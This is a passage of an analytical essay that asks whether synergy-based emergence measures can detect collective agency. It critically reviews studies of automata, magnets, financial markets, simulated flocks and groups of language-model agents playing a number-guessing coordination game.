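In *Pairwise and high-order dependencies in the cryptocurrency trading network*, Scagliarini, Pappalardo and colleagues (2022) studied up to 99 cryptocurrencies on the exchange Kraken during 2020 and 2021. They divided the two years into 104 weekly windows and used minute-by-minute price changes. For each currency, they searched for the group of up to five others whose past was most redundant about its next price change, and for the group whose past was most synergistic. They measured both with a version of O-information adapted to time series.

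Throughout 2020, redundancy was high and synergy low. In the first half of 2021, redundancy fell and synergy rose, and for the rest of the year both stayed steady and fairly high. Scagliarini and colleagues suggest that heavy trading triggered a shift to a more complex market. The number of currencies on the exchange also grew, from 60 in 2020 to 99 in 2021. A search for the most synergistic group has more combinations to choose from when there are more currencies, which may explain some of the rise in synergy but would not explain the fall in redundancy. A measure of how well single currencies predict one another showed no such shift, only brief peaks around events such as the turmoil at the start of the pandemic.

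Stablecoins, whose issuers peg them to another asset, usually the dollar, appeared in synergistic groups more often than other currencies did. The data included only six of them, and individually they had little influence on the other currencies. If synergy were a sign of membership in a collective agent, the leading members of this agent would be tokens designed to hold a steady price.

*An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation* (2026) also reports that market sectors store information synergistically, meaning that information found only in combinations of sectors now is still there in combinations later. The three bits that keep their parity do this too, and it is close to what Rosas and colleagues call causal decoupling. The paper uses "distributed computation" to mean operations such as storing, copying and erasing information, and it finds that financial institutions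 copy and erase more than most other sectors. A market can perform these operations without computing anything for a purpose of its own.

Rocchi, Tsui and Saad (2016), in *Emerging interdependence between stock values during financial crashes*, examined the daily closing prices from 2000 to 2015 of 97 companies in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. For each pair of shares, they measured transfer entropy, which is how much one share's past helps predict another's future once the other's own past is taken into account. Because noise alone produces some transfer entropy, they compared the results with a null model, in which they scrambled each price series to keep its rhythm of fluctuations but destroy its relation to the others.

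In most periods, little information flowed between shares from day to day. The flow rose sharply around the crash of 2008 and again during the Eurozone debt crisis, but the effect faded at longer delays. The null model showed no such increase, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Transfer entropy between pairs does not measure synergy, so the study is evidence only about interdependence. If interdependence were a sign of agency, the London market would have looked most like an agent while it was crashing. A more ordinary explanation for the increase is that investors in a crisis react to the same news and to one another's losses, much as the people in Searle's park all run from the same rain.

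### Comparing the scores

It would be tempting to rank these systems from least to most emergent, but the studies measured different things.

| System | Parts | Target | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 90, ring of 17 | Groups of cells | Another cell at the same step | Information from the best group | None from 15 cells, all of it from 16 |
| Rule 30 | A cell's history and two neighbours | The cell's next state | PID | 0.811 bits of synergy |
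| Game of Life | 225 cells | Particle types after 1,000 steps | Ψ | 0.58 bits |
| Ising model (Marinazzo and colleagues) | Two opposite neighbours | The spin between them | PID, two methods | Synergy peaks in the disordered phase |
| Ising model (Lyu and colleagues) | Two opposite neighbours | The spin between them | PID, a third method | Synergy lowest near the critical point |
| Energy cascade | Four energy signals | Each signal later | Shares of the information provided | Synergy minor |
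| Cryptocurrencies | Up to five currencies | Another currency's next price change | O-information over time | Synergy rises in early 2021 |
| FTSE 100 | Single shares | Another share's later returns | Transfer entropy | Peaks around two crises |

The 0.811 bits for Rule 30 and the 0.58 for the Game of Life come from different measures, so the higher number does not show that Rule 30 is more emergent. The first is a portion of the information about one binary cell, so it can never exceed 1 bit. The second has no fixed maximum, since a macro variable with more possible values can carry more bits. The systems can still be compared by whether each scores high on its own measure. Rules 30, 60 and 90 clearly do, the Game of Life passes the test for emergence, the magnet and the cryptocurrency market score high under some conditions, and the energy cascade does not score high.

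### How far a high score should shift an opinion

Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that 5% of the groups an auditor examines are collective agents, and that 90% of collective agents score high. If 60% of the other groups also score high, the likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. Out of 1,000 groups, 45 collective agents and 570 other groups would then score high:

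P(agent | high score) = 45 / (45 + 570) ≈ 7%

The high score raises the auditor's estimate that the group is an agent from 5% to about 7%, which would hardly justify treating the group differently. Even if every collective agent scored high, the estimate would rise to only about 8%. The result depends most on the 60% of other groups that also score high. If only 10% of them did, the original calculation would give 32%, and the score would be well worth computing.

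The controls don't show the true figure, because researchers picked many of these systems for their already famous collective behaviour rather than at random. *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) used O-information to examine large systems as a class. It found that synergy typically outweighs redundancy in them, and that a few extreme cases do not account for this. If that carried over to real groups, the 60% could be too low. It may not carry over, since members of a real group often share information and imitate one another, which produces redundancy. An auditor would need scores from groups that resemble the suspected agent in size and activity but that nobody takes to be agents, such as crowds or sets of unconnected workers who respond to the same instructions.

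Raising the threshold helps only if collective agents tend to score higher than everything else. The Rule 90 ring already has the most synergistic O-information possible for its size, so any threshold that excluded it would also exclude every collective agent of the same size.

Once one score is known, a second may add very little evidence, because the scores are far from independent. They are all calculated from the same records, and most respond to the same synergy, so a parity-like pattern that raises one is likely to raise others. Their likelihood ratios therefore can't simply be multiplied. If five pieces of evidence were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would be about 7.6, which would raise the 5% to 29%.

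### Whether gliders and markets are agents

This argument assumes that the controls are not agents, which someone could deny. The best candidate for an agent in the Game of Life is the glider, a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Its cells change but the pattern persists, and Rosas and colleagues call such particles "self-sustaining". One might say that a glider is an agent in a thin sense, with survival as its goal.

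On the interpretive conception, though, supposing that a glider wants to travel along the diagonal predicts nothing more than supposing that it does travel along the diagonal. If there is an obstacle in the way, the glider doesn't steer around it and usually breaks up or turns into something else. It also has no states that represent the board, which the functional conception requires. The organisational conception is the most favourable to it, because the pattern persists. But the glider does nothing different when its persistence is in danger, and it is a weaker candidate on this conception than the self-copying patterns in some other automata.

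Even if gliders are agents, this result does not show that the score detects them. The Ψ of 0.58 was calculated for a list of the particle types on a board where two particles collide. If it indicated an agent, that agent would be the board, or perhaps the list, rather than a glider.

The case for agency is stronger for markets. People say that the market "expects" a rate cut, and they have some reason to. Rocchi and colleagues mention the efficient market hypothesis, according to which prices reflect all available information. They consider it too simple, but to the extent that it is true, prices work a little like beliefs. No trader needs to have all the information that prices reflect, so these would be beliefs of the market as a whole.

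It is much harder to find anything in a market that works like a desire. Each trader wants to make money, but a buyer wants a low price and a seller a high one, and neither they nor the market was pursuing the price at which they trade. A price's return to its old level after a disturbance is not enough to show a desire, because a thermostat also returns a room to its old temperature, and a thermostat falls short of even the modest functional agency that Miehling and colleagues describe. In 2008 the market did nothing to stop its own fall. Governments and central banks intervened, and they are better candidates for group agents because they have stated aims and procedures for acting on them. The company that runs an exchange is a candidate for the same reasons, but the price data do not record its decisions.

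The calculations also leave out the traders. The cryptocurrency and FTSE studies both use series of prices as the parts, so a high score describes relations among currencies or shares, which have no goals to combine. The same prices could have come from a handful of traders or from millions.

If "agent" were defined loosely enough to include markets and gliders, a high score would be better evidence of agency, because fewer of the high-scoring controls would be false alarms. But the conclusion would be less useful to the auditor, because knowing that a group is an agent in the sense that a glider is one gives no reason to expect it to pursue a goal that none of its members has.

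## Simulated flocks and the claim of joint agency

Flocks are a harder case than magnets or turbulence because the individuals are modelled on animals and some researchers describe the flock as an agent. Many simulated flocks are based on Craig Reynolds's 1987 model. Its birds, called boids, follow three rules. Each boid steers towards the centre of the flock, steers away from its nearest neighbour, and aligns its heading with those of the boids around it.

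### Ten boids and their centre of mass

Rosas and colleagues applied Ψ to ten boids, with the flock's centre of mass as the macro variable, and varied the strength of the avoidance rule. Without avoidance, the boids circled a slowly moving centre, and with strong avoidance they scattered. Between these extremes, flocks kept forming and breaking up, and the centre of mass traced a smooth path. Ψ was positive only in this middle range. It was not positive for the scattered boids because their centre of mass predicted its own future poorly. The centre of the circling boids predicted its future well, but the separate predictions of that future from each of the ten boids added up to more.

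That sum is misleading, because boids that circle together carry much the same information and Ψ subtracts it once for each of them. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, add the excess back:

Ψ₁ = Ψ + (n − 1) × Red

Here n is the number of parts and Red is the information about V′ that all of them share. Further corrections deal with information shared by all parts but one, all but two, and so on. The drawback is that the corrected score, unlike Ψ, depends on a redundancy rule. The rule used here is the common one, which takes the smallest amount of information any single part gives about V′.

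The data came from 20 simulations at each of three avoidance strengths and from six recordings of real animals. Each recording showed a school of ten ayu, a Japanese fish, filmed from above in a shallow tank.

| Group of ten | Movement | Ψ | Ψ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boids, no avoidance | Circling together | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Boids, medium avoidance | Flocks form and break up | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Boids, high avoidance | Almost random | 0.34 | Barely changed |
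| Real fish | Schooling | −0.01 | 0.98 |

So two groups that plainly move together score as emergent only after the correction. For the fish, Δ stayed negative after correction, at −1.10. Sas and colleagues take this to suggest that there is no "downward causation" in the school, although a negative Δ does not rule it out, just as a negative Ψ does not rule out emergence.

The ranking of the simulated flocks also depends on how many corrections the score includes. With the first correction, the medium flock still scores highest. With all of them, the circling flock does, so anyone who used the score to measure agency would have to call it the most agent-like of the three. Sas and colleagues had not expected this ranking, and they want to see more settings explored before drawing a firm conclusion.

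Ten birds that ignore one another can produce a positive score. Suppose each bird's velocity has a correlation of 0.9 with its own velocity a moment later, and the velocities follow a normal distribution. The average velocity of the ten then gives about 1.20 bits about its own next value. Each bird gives only about 0.06 bits, because it contributes a tenth of the average. Subtracting the ten birds' information from the 1.20 bits leaves a Ψ of about 0.59. The first correction raises this to 1.14, because the redundancy rule treats ten separate pieces of information as one shared piece. These figures can't be compared directly with those in the table, since Sas and colleagues first converted positions into changes in distance from a centre. Still, an obvious control would be a set of boids with all three rules switched off. Both studies varied only the avoidance rule and left the other two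 on.

### A hundred birds that minimise free energy

Neither of these studies concludes that a flock is an agent. *What the flock knows that the birds do not* (Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo, 2025) does, and it is the clearest published attempt to infer agency from synergy.

Their birds work by active inference, a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. An active inference agent has a model of how hidden states of the world, z, produce what it observes, o. It also has beliefs, q, about which hidden state is the real one. Its free energy measures how badly all this fits together:

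F = log(1/p(o)) + D(q(z) ‖ p(z | o))

The first term is the surprise of the observation under the agent's model. The second is the distance between its beliefs and the ones it would get by applying Bayes' theorem to the observation. An agent can reduce the first term by acting so that it observes what its model predicts, and the second by revising its beliefs.

Researchers have applied the same idea to groups of simple agents. In one model of a growing embryo, each cell infers its place in the body from its neighbours' chemical signals and sends out its own. Together, the cells form a body shape that can rebuild itself after damage. Maisto and colleagues also mention a proposal that cancer can arise when cells lose contact with these signals and return to pursuing single-cell goals.

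The simulation places 100 birds on a 10-by-10 grid, one in each cell. Each bird has one of four headings and observes the headings of its eight neighbours. Its model of how those headings relate to its own incorporates Reynolds' three rules, and it prefers to see its neighbours keep their current headings. From a random start, the birds gradually align. Because every cell is occupied, a "flock" here is a patch of birds with the same heading rather than a group moving through open space.

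The grid comes from the Potts model, a relative of the Ising magnet in which a spin can have more than two directions. Maisto and colleagues also measure how orderly the flock is with that model's energy function, which in their version counts how many neighbouring pairs share a heading. This is a good measure of alignment. But spin lattices can show synergy without containing any agents, so the natural comparison would be a grid of spins that line up by a fixed rule, with no beliefs and no free energy to minimise. If that grid's synergy were just as high, the flock's synergy would not come from the birds' inferences.

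### The predator

A predator appears at a random place at step 5, when the birds have only begun to line up, and vanishes at the next step. Another appears somewhere else at step 35, when a large flock has formed. Any bird that senses a predator enters a "stress" state for two steps and turns at random. The stress spreads to its neighbours, which also turn at random for two steps. Afterwards, each bird ignores danger for ten steps.

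Maisto and colleagues ran this simulation 500 times and discarded 32 runs in which stress from the first predator had not died down before the second arrived. The rules ensured that stress spread in the same way both times. But alignment fell sooner after the second predator than after the first, when it kept rising briefly before it fell. They describe this as a faster response by the larger flock and suggest that information may travel through it more efficiently.

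A simpler explanation is that the same amount of stress destroys far more order when there is more order to destroy. A bird in a fully aligned flock has the same heading as all eight of its neighbours. If it picks one of the four headings at random, it will match two neighbours on average, six fewer than before. In a disordered grid, a bird matches about two neighbours both before and after a random turn. At step 5, the birds beyond the reach of the stress were also still lining up, which would hide the damage for a few steps.

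Calling the faster fall a better response also assumes that the flock benefits from losing its order faster. In this simulation, the predator catches no birds, and turning makes no bird safer. Real flocks may well confuse predators by scattering, which is the strategy Maisto and colleagues had in mind, but testing this would require a predator that can be confused.

### Synergy about the predator's position

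The main result comes from a further analysis of 1,000 runs. Maisto and colleagues used the headings of two birds as the sources and the quadrant of the grid that held the predator as the target. They computed the four PID terms for all 4,950 pairs of birds at each of 60 steps, using the same redundancy rule as Sas and colleagues. For a null model, they shuffled the predator's positions 500 times.

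Averaged over all pairs, the unique and redundant information never rose above the null model. Only the synergy did, and only for the second predator. It peaked shortly after the predator appeared, declined, and then recovered slightly. The result also depended on how far apart the two birds were:

| Distance between the two birds | First predator | Second predator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | Significant | Significant |
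| 3 cells | Not significant | Significant |
| 5 cells | Not significant | Significant |
| 7 cells | Not significant | Not significant |

Maisto and colleagues conclude that the flock has implicit collective knowledge of where the predator is, which goes beyond what individual birds have.

A small calculation suggests where the synergy comes from. Suppose two neighbouring birds always share a heading unless the predator is in their quadrant, in which case each turns at random. The flock's direction varies from run to run, so one bird's heading alone gives no information about the predator. But if the two headings differ, the predator must be in the birds' quadrant. Together the headings give about 0.49 bits of information about the predator's position, all of it synergy. This would also explain why the effect is stronger for the second predator, since differing headings indicate a predator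 only among birds that normally agree.

On this account, the synergy depends on what the observer doesn't know. Someone who knew which way the flock had been flying could get the same 0.49 bits from a single bird by seeing whether it was off course. The analysis pools 1,000 runs without recording the flock's direction in each, so information that one bird could have supplied counts as information that only a pair can supply.

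The analysis also uses only the birds' headings and omits their stress states, which are most obviously about predators. A bird next to the predator is stressed because it has just sensed the predator, so its stress state is good evidence of the predator's position. The result shows that single headings carry no detectable information about the predator, but this doesn't rule out that single birds carry some.

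Even if the information were spread across the birds, nothing in the simulation uses it. No bird compares two headings to work out where the predator is, and the flock does not turn away from that place. When a stone falls into a pond, an observer may need to watch several floating leaves to work out where it fell, but few people would say that the leaves collectively know where it fell.

### The argument for joint agency

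Maisto and colleagues define agency as the capacity to sense, infer and act purposefully, and say that joint agency arises when perception, cognition and action extend beyond a single individual. They look for a primitive form of joint agency, without shared plans or any idea of "we", and say the birds remain agents in their own right.

Their argument starts with a statistical boundary. They identify a set of birds that separates the flock from the birds outside it, and treat some of these as the flock's senses and others as its means of action. On this view, the response to the predator counts as collective sensing and reacting, and the synergy as collective knowledge. They also appeal to the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), according to which any effective controller must embody a model of what it controls. No bird has a model of the whole flock, so they suggest that the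 flock itself is such a model, through the way its members interact.

The theorem applies to something that already regulates successfully, and it is hard to say what this flock regulates. It doesn't keep the predator away or stay in order when the predator comes. Maisto and colleagues include purposeful action in their definition, and the simulation offers the least evidence for that part. They say that in simple biological systems, a structure that produces collective outcomes can take the place of intentions. That is plausible for an embryo that rebuilds its shape after damage. The flock lines up again once the stress has passed, but this is weak evidence of purpose, because a heated magnet also regains its order as it cools.

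### Drawing a blanket around the flock

The boundary in the first step is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. The idea comes from Judea Pearl's work on networks of variables. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement, and movement or a power surge can set off the alarm, which may lead a neighbour to call. The blanket of "movement" contains the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. Someone who knows about all four learns nothing more about movement from the neighbour's call.

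Maisto and colleagues claim to have found a blanket around a flock, but they report no test for independence of this kind. They counted how often each pair of birds shared a heading during a period, then used a standard technique from graph theory, the Fiedler vector, to place the birds along a line so that those that often shared a heading were close together. They labelled birds well above zero on this line "internal", birds well below zero "external", and those nearest zero, typically 10 to 20% of the birds, the blanket.

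This procedure would find a blanket almost anywhere. If birds chose among four headings at random, any two of them would share a heading at least once in six steps with a probability of 1 − (3/4)⁶, or about 82%. That is enough agreement to place all the birds on a line, and some 10 to 20% of them are bound to be nearest to zero. Reversing the line is just as correct mathematically, and it swaps the flock and the environment.

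The blanket and the knowledge that supposedly belong to the same agent also come from different stages of the simulation and different sets of birds. The blanket that Maisto and colleagues show covers steps 1 to 6 of a run, but in discussing the predator, they describe the birds at step 5 as "still close to a random configuration". The synergy that stands out on average comes 30 steps later, and they computed it for every pair on the grid, including birds outside any flock.

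### The dispute over Markov blankets

A better procedure would fix these faults, but researchers also dispute, more generally, whether a blanket could mark an agent at all. Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between a system and its surroundings. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets does not establish Friston blankets.

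One of their examples is the knee-jerk reflex. A nerve signal in the spine makes the leg kick, and either the patient's own motor command or a doctor's hammer can trigger the signal. Because the hammer is another cause of the same effect, it belongs to the blanket of the motor command, just as the power surge belongs to the blanket of "movement". If the blanket were literally the patient's boundary, the hammer would be part of that boundary. Adding detail to the model, such as the tendon that the hammer strikes, changes the blanket's contents, although the patient's body has not changed.

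They make a similar point about a 2013 simulation in which Friston found blankets in a "primordial soup" of drifting particles. He used a spectral method, related to the one in the flock study, to select the eight most densely connected particles as the inside. Selecting a different number would have moved the boundary. Also requiring the system to minimise free energy would exclude few systems, since researchers have described even the Watt governor, a mechanical device that regulates engine speed, as doing that.

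Defenders of the approach disagree with this. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replies that there is only one kind of blanket, which has different properties in different mathematical settings, much as the number 1 has a next number among the whole numbers but not among the real numbers. On this view, blankets are useful fictions, and scientists should judge a model of a boundary by how well it fits the evidence. Friston, in a commentary published with the article, also denies that there are two kinds, but says that the aim is to model the real boundaries of real systems. He adds that no single blanket is privileged.

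Neither reply helps the argument for joint agency much. If blankets are useful fictions, drawing one around a flock shows that it can be useful to treat the flock as a unit, but the same is true of a traffic jam. If no blanket is privileged, the same 100 birds may contain many overlapping candidates, and we need another criterion to decide which of them, if any, is an agent.

*One person's modus ponens* (2022), another defence, makes this problem worse. It cites a mathematical result that the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as a system gains dimensions, if the blanket is allowed to leak a little. The result is a reply to critics who say that many interesting systems have no blanket, but if nearly every large system has one, having one is hardly evidence of anything.

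The strict version has the opposite problem, because it can exclude clear cases of agents. In another commentary, Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (Rosas co-developed the theory behind Ψ) describe someone who memorises a phone number from a piece of paper and then puts the paper away in a box. The person's memory and the paper now share information that is absent from the person's present sensations and movements, so these no longer separate inside from outside. They suggest using the whole history of sensations and movements instead, which restores the independence under mild assumptions. In their response to the commentaries, Bruineberg and colleagues maintain that Friston blankets need extra assumptions of this sort, and that these should be stated openly.

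Another difficulty with flocks is that their members come and go. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) handles such objects by letting the blanket move and change its membership. This should track a flock's location better. But the method is also meant to work for flames, so applying it successfully to a flock would show that the flock is an object without settling whether it is an agent.

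The philosopher Wanja Wiese offers probably the most useful reply for the flock. Wiese says that many theories of the mind simply assume a boundary between a system and its environment, and that the free energy approach may do so too. But the approach adds the idea that a system's internal states encode beliefs about what lies outside. The case for the flock would then rest on these beliefs rather than on the blanket. It would have to show that the internal birds jointly encode where the predator is and that the flock's behaviour depends on that encoding.

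### A flock that steers by what it knows

A simulation could test this. The predator would have to stay for a while and be able to catch birds, and the birds would need open space to escape into. Each bird would receive a faint signal that reveals which side the predator is on only when compared with another bird's signal, like the two inputs of an XOR. If the flock then turned away from the predator more often than chance, it would have to be using synergistic information, because the birds would have started with no other kind. As a check, the experimenter could remove the relationship between neighbours' signals while keeping each signal the same when viewed alone. The flock should then turn away no more often than chance.

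Even then, a single bird might have done the comparing. If one bird received its neighbour's signal, combined it with its own and led the others away, that bird would know where the predator was and the rest would be following it. The case for collective knowledge would be much stronger if the flock turned correctly when no single bird's full state, including its stress, had revealed the predator's position beforehand. Researchers could measure this with mutual information, as Maisto and colleagues did for headings.

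The blanket needs a separate test. Once the blanket birds' headings are known, the internal birds' headings should give no further information about the external birds' headings, or at least much less than when the "blanket" is a random set of birds of the same size. Maisto and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could run both this test and the comparison with a plain spin lattice on the existing flock.

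## Experiments with artificial agents

The simulated birds responded only to their neighbours' headings. Language models can take on a goal stated in words and reason about how to reach it, so a group of them is a more promising candidate for a collective agent. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) computed emergence scores for 600 such groups. Riedl assigned the groups to conditions at random and recorded whether each succeeded at its task, so the scores can be compared with performance.

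### The guessing game

Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses have to add up to a hidden target. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They cannot see one another's guesses and don't know how many agents are playing. Roberts and Goldstone (2011) introduced the game for groups of people in *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, comparing it to a potluck dinner where each guest decides separately how much food to bring.

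The game is hard because agents that reason alike make the same guess. In a plain-language summary of the study, Riedl (2026) gives an example in which the target is 55. If all ten agents guess 5, the total is 50, which is too low, and if they all guess 6, the total is 60, which is too high. Agents that all change their guesses together will swing between these totals. The group could reach 55 if five agents guessed 5 and five guessed 6, but nobody can tell the agents who should guess which number.

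The agents were copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In preliminary runs, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%, and Riedl settled on groups of ten because they seemed to find the game hardest. There were 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- In the plain condition, the prompt states the goal and recommends a binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the range that is still possible.
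- In the persona condition, each agent also receives a short biography. One is a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- In the theory-of-mind condition, agents have personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to adapt their own guesses to complement them.

The last instruction had a visible effect on the agents' written reasoning. One agent rounded its guess down because others might round theirs up.

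### Three tests and two kinds of shuffling

Riedl recorded how far each guess was from an equal share of the target and split each agent's values into a lower and an upper half. The macro variable was the group's error (the total minus the target), split the same way.

The pairwise test takes the present guesses of two agents as sources and their joint next guesses as the target of a PID. The group's score is the median synergy over all 45 pairs. The second test is Ψ, which here compares how well the group's error predicts its own next value with what the ten agents predict about that value one by one. The triplet test uses two quantities:

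I₃ = I(X₁, X₂, X₃; V′)

G₃ = I₃ − max [ I(X₁, X₂; V′), I(X₁, X₃; V′), I(X₂, X₃; V′) ]

I₃ is how much three agents together reveal about the group's next error, and G₃ is how much more they reveal than the best pair among them. Riedl again takes the median, this time over all 120 triplets.

Games last at most a few dozen rounds, and in such short records chance patterns inflate estimates of information. Riedl therefore compared each score with scores from shuffled data. One kind of shuffling randomly swaps the guesses within a round among the agents. The total for the round stays the same, but an agent that always guesses low no longer does so in the shuffled data. The other kind, as the appendix describes it, reorders the rounds in short blocks and keeps all ten guesses from a round together.

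Shuffling whole rounds is a weak control, because it also breaks up each agent's habits. Suppose ten agents ignore one another, and each agent's guess has a correlation of 0.9 with its previous guess. Sorted into halves, their guesses give a Ψ of about 0.16 bits. Each pair has about 0.41 bits of synergy, because Riedl's main analysis uses the Williams and Beer redundancy rule, which gives a positive synergy for two independent copies. Shuffling the rounds in blocks of two lowers Ψ to about 0.03 bits and synergy to about 0.11 bits, so given enough rounds, these agents would pass both tests even though they are unconnected.

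Shifting each agent's record in time separately would avoid this problem, since it would preserve the habits and destroy only the relations between agents. Riedl writes in the main text that the second shuffle does this, but the procedure in the appendix does not. Riedl took other precautions, such as removing time trends and, in one analysis, subtracting the behaviour of simulated agents that carry out a binary search mechanically. Groups of these agents solve the game only when the target is divisible by the size of the group.

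### Scores above the null model

Groups in all three conditions scored higher than the shuffled data. With time trends removed, the typical Ψ was above its null value in the plain condition (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶), the persona condition (p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷) and the theory-of-mind condition (p = 0.02). Pairwise synergy was significant in 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of theory-of-mind groups.

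The plain groups are the most informative for the question of agency. They passed the tests for emergence comfortably, yet their I₃ was indistinguishable from zero, which means that three of these agents together gave almost no information about where the group was heading. Riedl and Rosas, discussing the experiment in 2026, describe these groups as having strong synergy over time but little coordinated alignment.

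The null model also affects which condition looks most emergent. In one check, Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and repeated the pairwise test. When Riedl removed time trends, the plain and persona groups showed clear synergy and the theory-of-mind groups showed none (p = 0.99). When Riedl subtracted the mechanical searchers instead, only the theory-of-mind groups passed (p = 0.025), while the plain groups did not (p = 0.999). Riedl considers the second version the better test of coordination because it removes what agents would do just by following the feedback. That is reasonable, but it means the synergy in the plain groups may come mostly from ten agents separately following the same feedback.

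For single groups, the evidence from Ψ is surprisingly weak. Only about 21 of the 600 runs (3.5%) were significant at the 5% level. About 30 would be significant by chance if there were no emergence and the test worked exactly as intended. But when Riedl pooled all the runs using Fisher's method, the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

These results are compatible because Fisher's method uses every p-value, including those that are only slightly low. It adds up −2 ln p over all the runs and compares the total with the one expected by chance. If each of the 600 runs had a p-value of 0.25, none would be significant, but the pooled p-value would be about 10⁻¹⁷. Pooling hundreds of groups can therefore give strong evidence of a tendency that is too small to detect in any one of them.

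The pooled result therefore shows that the runs as a whole depart from the null model. It does not identify any particular group as emergent, and an auditor usually has to assess a single group. If groups without emergence pass 5% of the time and these groups pass 3.5% of the time, a pass would be slight evidence against emergence. The true false-alarm rate may be lower than 5% in such short games, but the test would still miss nearly every group. Pooling also magnifies any flaw in the null model, since a shuffle that makes each score look slightly too high would produce the same pattern.

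### Alignment and success

The theory-of-mind groups differed from the others mainly in their stability. Their I₃ was much higher than in the other two conditions, so three agents together gave more information about where the group was heading. But their G₃ was lower than in the plain groups (p = 0.036), meaning that most of the information from three agents was already available from two of them. Riedl and Rosas describe this pairwise alignment with the group's error as redundancy, which keeps the agents aimed at the same goal. The groups that looked most like a single agent were stable mainly because their agents carried overlapping information, while synergy was more prominent in the less stable groups.

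The agents also became more different from one another. Riedl tested whether some agents consistently guessed higher or lower than others, or changed their guesses at different rates. These differences were more common with personas than without them, and most common in the theory-of-mind condition. The particular personas in a group made no detectable difference.

*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) covers 208 runs in which groups of language models exchanged messages without assigned roles. Groups that mixed different models developed more varied behaviour than groups of one model, and members compensated when another agent failed. Agents running in isolation showed almost none of this. They are a good control for testing whether the differences come from interaction, but they do not show whether the interacting group has a goal.

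Success rates in Riedl's three conditions did not differ significantly, and neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself. Their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014), so groups with more synergy succeeded more often when redundancy was also high. Riedl estimates that each increases the benefit of the other by 27%.

The game ends when a group succeeds, so failing groups play longer and have more time to develop synergy, which could make synergy look harmful in this analysis. Riedl therefore measured both quantities over the first ten rounds and reweighted the data to allow for the 23% of groups that had finished by then. Riedl also tested whether the theory-of-mind instruction raised success by raising synergy. The estimated effect was small and narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.053).

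If synergy identified groups that were pursuing a goal, we would expect it to correlate at least roughly with success, even without redundancy. The interaction between the two suggests ordinary coordination, in which agents do well at this game when they agree on the direction and differ in how far they move.

### Other models and human groups

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. The pooled test for pairwise synergy was highly significant for all four, but the other measures gave conflicting results.

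| Model | Success: plain | Success: persona | Success: theory of mind | Ψ, pooled p | G₃, pooled p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 | < 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.662 | < 0.001 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

Gemini's groups succeeded most often but failed the pooled test for Ψ, though they passed a separate test against shuffled data in two of the three conditions. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, had significant Ψ in 3.3% of runs, almost the same share as GPT-4.1, but its pooled p-value was 1. The share of significant runs is therefore a poor guide to the pooled result.

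Most groups of the small Llama model failed because they kept swinging between too high and too low, which made them easy to predict. I₃ was significant in 15.8% of the Llama groups, compared with 2% of the GPT-4.1 groups. A group stuck in a loop can be easier to predict than one that is solving its problem, as with the team in the earlier example that alternates between on target and off target.

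Qwen3 agents had a different problem because they treated their own guesses as the group's total. When told that 8 was too low and 9 too high, an agent would look for a whole number between them and reread its instructions over and over. Riedl worked around this by adding a line telling agents to repeat their last guess if they found themselves re-evaluating it more than once.

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared several language models with the human players from 2011. When told the size of their error, human groups typically corrected about 77% of it, while the models overcorrected by about 39%. Human groups also improved from game to game, while the models mostly did not. Mixing different models made the guesses more varied but did not improve performance. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so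 the gap may be smaller for current ones.

Some people kept the same guess for a whole game, so the others had fewer players to coordinate with. The share of people who did this rose from 4% in groups of two or three to 19% in groups of ten or more. No language model did this. Maini and colleagues then trained a model to change its guess less often, and groups with an intermediate tendency to keep the same guess often solved the most games.

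The steady players would add nothing to an emergence score, even though holding still may be one of the most useful things a member of a large group can do in this game. A guess that never changes has no uncertainty, so it has no mutual information with anything and contributes nothing to Ψ or to the synergy of any pair.

### Whose goal it is

Riedl's groups clearly have something to aim at, unlike the ring of cells or the magnet. But the goal comes from the prompt given to every agent in every condition: "Your goal is to help your group sum to the mystery number." Roberts and Goldstone likewise designed the human game so that reaching the shared goal was each player's only incentive.

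An assigned goal is one that someone outside the group gives to the group or its members. A group's own goal would be one that the group pursues even though nobody assigned it and no member has it. The distinction matters for the safety worry about inadvertent collective agents, because a developer already knows about a goal written in every prompt and could find it by questioning any single agent.

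An assigned goal need not rule out agency. On the functional view of Miehling and colleagues, someone else may set the goal, so a team that pursued it flexibly could count as an agent. An employee who carries out a manager's plan is also an agent, but employees have other goals and can refuse. In the guessing game, a group can't show a goal that differs from its members' goal, so we can't tell from its success whether ten agents share a goal or the group is an eleventh agent with a goal of its own.

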